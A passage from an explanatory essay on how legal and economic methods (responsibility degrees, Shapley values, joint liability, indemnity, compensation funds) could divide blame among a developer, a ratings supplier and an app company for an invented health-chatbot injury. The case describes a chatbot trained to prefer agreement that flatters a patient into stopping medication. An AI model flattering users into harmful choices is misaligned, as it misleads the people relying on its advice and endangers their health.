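Suppose a committee approves something by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one member's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each member has a degree of 1/6.

This helps assign responsibility to the 500 raters, none of whom made a noticeable difference alone. If 200 of them would have had to rate differently before the grader stopped preferring agreement, then each rater who contributed to the preference has a small but nonzero degree of responsibility, 1/200.

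The method works less well for the companies because it needs an outcome that either happened or didn't. With all three careless, the earlier injury table has 10 injuries per million users. An investigator could count either "more than 3 injuries" or "more than 5 injuries" as the harm to explain:

| Harm to explain | Developer | Supplier | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 injuries per million | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
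| More than 5 injuries per million | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The developer has a degree of 1 at either threshold, since its care alone would have cut the injuries to one. But raising the threshold from 3 to 5 drops the app company's degree to 0 and doubles the supplier's. The degrees also don't add up to 1, so they aren't shares. They are more useful for checking whether a party's choice mattered at all than for dividing an award.

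Chockler and Halpern's separate definition of blame is more helpful. A party's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it believed before it acted. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A ratings supplier that had to guess how heavily the developer would weight its ratings was in a similar position.

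### Averaging over every order

Investigators can use the Shapley value to calculate shares that add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Investigators suppose that the parties join one at a time and work out how much each adds on joining. A party's share is the average of that amount over every possible order.

Start with three careful companies and let them become careless one by one. If the developer goes first, the injury table gives 2 injuries, so the developer has added 2. If the supplier goes next, the number rises to 6, so the supplier has added 4. The app company takes it to 10 and adds the last 4. Here are all six orders:

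| Order of becoming careless | Developer adds | Supplier adds | App company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, supplier, app company | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Developer, app company, supplier | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Supplier, developer, app company | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Supplier, app company, developer | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| App company, developer, supplier | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| App company, supplier, developer | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 14 | 14 |

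Each row adds up to 10, so the total is 60. The developer's share is 32/60, or 53.3%, and the supplier and the app company each have 14/60, or 23.3%.

The division should consider more than the order that actually happened, in which the supplier collected its ratings, the developer trained the model, and then the app company released it to patients. Using that order alone would give the supplier no share of the blame, because bad ratings harm nobody until somebody trains on them. Timing alone shouldn't reduce a supplier's share or increase a deployer's.

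Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole, parties that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, a party that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for two separate harms add up to the shares for both together. None of these conditions concerns fault, but they are hard to dispute as rules for dividing causation.

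In one situation that fits the table, the developer's carelessness alone was enough to injure two of the ten users, and the app company's alone was enough to injure one. Another four injuries required carelessness by both the developer and the supplier, two required it by the developer and the app company, and the last required it by all three. Splitting each injury equally among the companies whose carelessness it required gives the developer 5⅓ injuries and the other two companies 2⅓ each, which match their Shapley shares.

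A weakness of this method is that the percentages are averages over ten injuries, but the user had one stroke. If the evidence showed that this user was one of the four injured by the developer and the supplier together, those two should each bear half the responsibility and the app company none. Usually nobody can tell which group a user belongs to, so the average is the best available estimate.

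The shares also depend on what counts as careful, because every number in the table comes from comparing a company's conduct with a particular precaution. An investigator who expected the developer only to halve the approval weight would need a new table. Hilbert similarly argues that in the layers of choices behind an AI system, each choice shapes the later ones, so nobody can simply multiply their probabilities. The law has always divided fault by a rule instead of deriving a precise figure from each party's conduct. The Shapley value is one such rule, and its method is transparent.

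### Equal causes, unequal fault

Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines the several meanings of saying that one cause was more important than another. The Shapley value captures only one of them, the average difference a party makes. It doesn't reflect what that party knew or how easily it could have acted differently.

The supplier and the app company have equal causal shares, but the app company may well be more at fault. It knew it was giving health advice and could easily have tested the chatbot, while the supplier may not have known that anyone would use its ratings to train a chatbot for patients.

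One way to include fault is to give each company a weight for it, multiply that weight by the company's causal share, and scale the results to total 100%. If the supplier seems half as much at fault as the others, its 14 becomes 7. The shares are then about 60% for the developer, 13% for the supplier and 26% for the app company. Nobody can measure this weight, and another investigator might choose a third instead of a half. Writing it down at least lets the two investigators see that they agree about causation and disagree about how much the supplier should have known.

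If the supplier wasn't careless at all, it should have no share. The investigators should then recalculate the other two shares, treating the tilted ratings as part of the situation that the developer and the app company faced. The developer adds 6 injuries if it goes first and 9 if it goes second, and the app company adds 1 if it goes first and 4 if it goes second. The averages are 7.5 and 2.5, so the developer has 75% of the responsibility and the app company has 25%. Simply deleting the supplier's 14 and keeping the others in the ratio of 32 to 14 would wrongly give them about 70% and 30%.

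For the rest of the calculation, suppose that the supplier's engineers knew about the health app and recommended the approval weight of 0.4. The investigators judge all three companies about equally careless and keep the causal shares. With 10% for the user, the companies divide the other 90%:

- Developer: 90% × 32/60 = 48%, or $480,000 of the $1 million loss.
- Supplier: 90% × 14/60 = 21%, or $210,000.
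- App company: 90% × 14/60 = 21%, or $210,000.

The 48% looks more exact than it is. It combines invented injury rates with judgments about the user and about the companies' carelessness, and in a real case the injury rates would be uncertain too. An honest investigator would say the developer was responsible for about half and give a range.

### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the supplier is bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, the user collects $480,000 from the developer and $210,000 from the app company, $690,000 in all, and loses the supplier's share. Under joint and several liability, the user collects the full $900,000 from the two solvent companies. They split the supplier's share in the ratio of 48 to 21, so the developer bears about 62.6% of the loss and the app company about 27.4%.

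There are compromises. Some states spread a missing share over everybody at fault, including the victim. Another compromise is California's split, which keeps joint liability only for economic losses. With $400,000 of the loss for pain and suffering, as before, the rounded results are:

| Rule | Developer bears | App company bears | User collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $480,000 | $210,000 | $690,000 |
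| California's split | $568,000 | $248,000 | $816,000 |
| Missing share spread over everyone at fault | $608,000 | $266,000 | $873,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $626,000 | $274,000 | $900,000 |

California also makes an exception for strict liability claims against companies in the supply chain of a single defective product. One of its appeals courts held in 1997, in a case about a bicycle, that these companies remain jointly liable for pain and suffering too. The exception would bring the user's recovery back to $900,000 if the court accepted that the chatbot was a product and that the ratings were part of it. It wouldn't help someone harmed by two separate products, as K.G.M. said she was.

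Joint liability can be harsh on a company that did very little wrong. In 1971 a woman driving a small car on a Walt Disney World ride was injured when her fiancé rammed her from behind. A jury put 85% of the fault on the fiancé, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and the Florida Supreme Court later upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Many states limited joint liability partly because of cases like this.

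The health app case is different because nobody's share is close to 1%. If the supplier can't pay, somebody else has to bear the loss. The developer chose the supplier, could have asked about its insurance, and profited from its ratings, while the user did none of this. Joint liability seems fairer here, at least for the developer. The app company has a stronger objection because it may not have known that the supplier existed, but it did choose the developer.

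The developer's share of responsibility is still 48% after it has paid 62.6%, because the supplier's bankruptcy changes nothing about the developer's conduct.

### Claims between the companies

A user who collects the whole award from one company under joint and several liability can't collect it again from the others. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) finds this limit in Pennsylvania's older cases. If the user takes $900,000 from the app company, the app company has to bring a contribution claim to recover about $626,000 from the developer.

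To win such a claim under the California instruction in FormsWorkflow's *3800. Comparative Fault Between and Among Tortfeasors*, the company that paid must show that the other company was negligent or committed some other tort, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm. The app company would therefore need evidence about the grader that only the developer has. It would also have to stay in business until it won. A small company that has just paid $900,000 may prefer to accept a poor settlement from a large one, and the final division will then reflect the companies' finances as much as their fault.

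Early settlements complicate this further. Suppose the developer settles with the user for $300,000 before trial, and the jury then assigns the shares above. If the law reduces the remaining claim by the amount paid, the other two companies owe $600,000 between them, although their shares total only $420,000. If it reduces the claim by the developer's share instead, they owe $420,000, and the user ends up $180,000 short. The second rule is fairer to the companies that didn't settle, but it makes settling risky for an injured person who doesn't yet know how much the grader mattered.

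Companies can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance how to divide liability. Gabison and Xian recommend that AI providers and their business customers do so by contract, because a provider can't anticipate every use of its system. They add that lawmakers and courts must first clarify who is liable without a contract, so the parties know what they are bargaining over.

In an indemnity contract, one company promises to cover another's losses. If the app company had promised to indemnify the developer, it would take on the developer's 48% and bear 69% of the loss in total, before counting the supplier's missing share. The user never signed that contract and could still sue the developer. If the app company had only $400,000, the developer could recover at most that amount from it.

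An indemnity can also give a developer less reason to test its grader and fix problems, because its customers pay for its mistakes. An app company asked to sign one should demand the test results, or at least a promise that the developer has checked medical questions for sycophancy, though a small company may not have the bargaining power to get either.

Insurance raises the same concern, but an insurer can address it by refusing to cover a health chatbot without a sycophancy test, or by charging more for it. In the invented case, the developer's carelessness costs up to $9 million per million users, so an insurer that knew about the approval weight would have good reason to ask for changes. But insurers may find it hard to price the risk of injury to so many users at once, and some have begun excluding harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. California also doesn't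 let companies insure against punitive damages, so Meta and YouTube would have to pay theirs themselves if the verdict stands.

### Paying victims from a common fund

Because each company's contribution is so hard to prove, Hilbert suggests borrowing from three American schemes for harms with uncertain causes.

The 1980 Superfund law funds the cleanup of polluted land. As Hilbert describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In practice the default is often harsher, because a polluter can owe the whole cost unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing it. In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted a very rough division. Two railroads had owned 19% of a contaminated site in California and leased it to a chemical distributor, since gone out of business, for 45% of the distributor's time there. Chemicals spilled on the railroads' part accounted for about two-thirds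 of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, raised that by half to allow for error, and made the railroads pay 9% of the cost.

In the chatbot case, this would require the developer to produce the injury table, which is sensible because the developer has the grader. But the railroads' arithmetic relied on the assumption that contamination grew in proportion to area and time. The chatbot's injuries depend on how the companies' failures combined, so multiplying a few percentages would miss the users who were hurt only because two companies were both careless. The burden of proof could also be too heavy for a small supplier that never saw the grader.

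Congress created the vaccine scheme in 1986. It taxes every dose and pays people for injuries that the law presumes a vaccine caused, unless the government shows otherwise. About 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the user within months, without anyone retraining a model. If all three companies were careless, a levy of $10 per user would cover the 10 injuries of $1 million each.

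A flat levy would charge a careful developer the same $10 as a careless one. Regulators could charge less for models that do well on sycophancy tests, but developers would then train for the tests. The list of presumed injuries would also be hard to write. Doctors know roughly which reactions a vaccine can cause and how soon they appear, whereas a chatbot can give bad advice about anything. Hilbert presents such funds as an addition to lawsuits based on fault, but the vaccine law also bars many lawsuits, including claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. AI companies would probably ask for the same protection in return for paying the levy.

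A 1957 law on nuclear accidents led to a system in which every reactor operator buys insurance, and all of them contribute to a common pool if damages from one operator's accident exceed its cover. This deals with insolvency better than joint liability does, because the money doesn't have to come from companies involved in the accident. It also gives operators a reason to watch one another. But the law caps the industry's total liability, which critics regard as a subsidy. A similar system for AI would also have to identify every company that adapts a model, which is much harder than identifying every nuclear reactor. Developers of harmless translation tools might reasonably object to paying for damage caused by a rival's hacking experiments.

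Hilbert also mentions the compensation program for workers exposed to radiation, which pays a claim if the exposure was at least as likely as not to have caused the illness and resolves uncertainty in the worker's favor. A similar rule could change the result for the user in the invented case. If the developer only had to halve the approval weight, the user had only a 40% chance of staying on the pills and would normally lose in court. If the experts' estimates ranged from 30% to 55%, a fund that used the upper end would pay.

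These schemes would get money to injured people sooner, and a fund is especially useful where the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody can identify it. But they would be a bad substitute for dividing the blame. A fund that pays without investigating why the chatbot praised the user has no reason to discover the approval weight, so the developer could leave it at 0.4.
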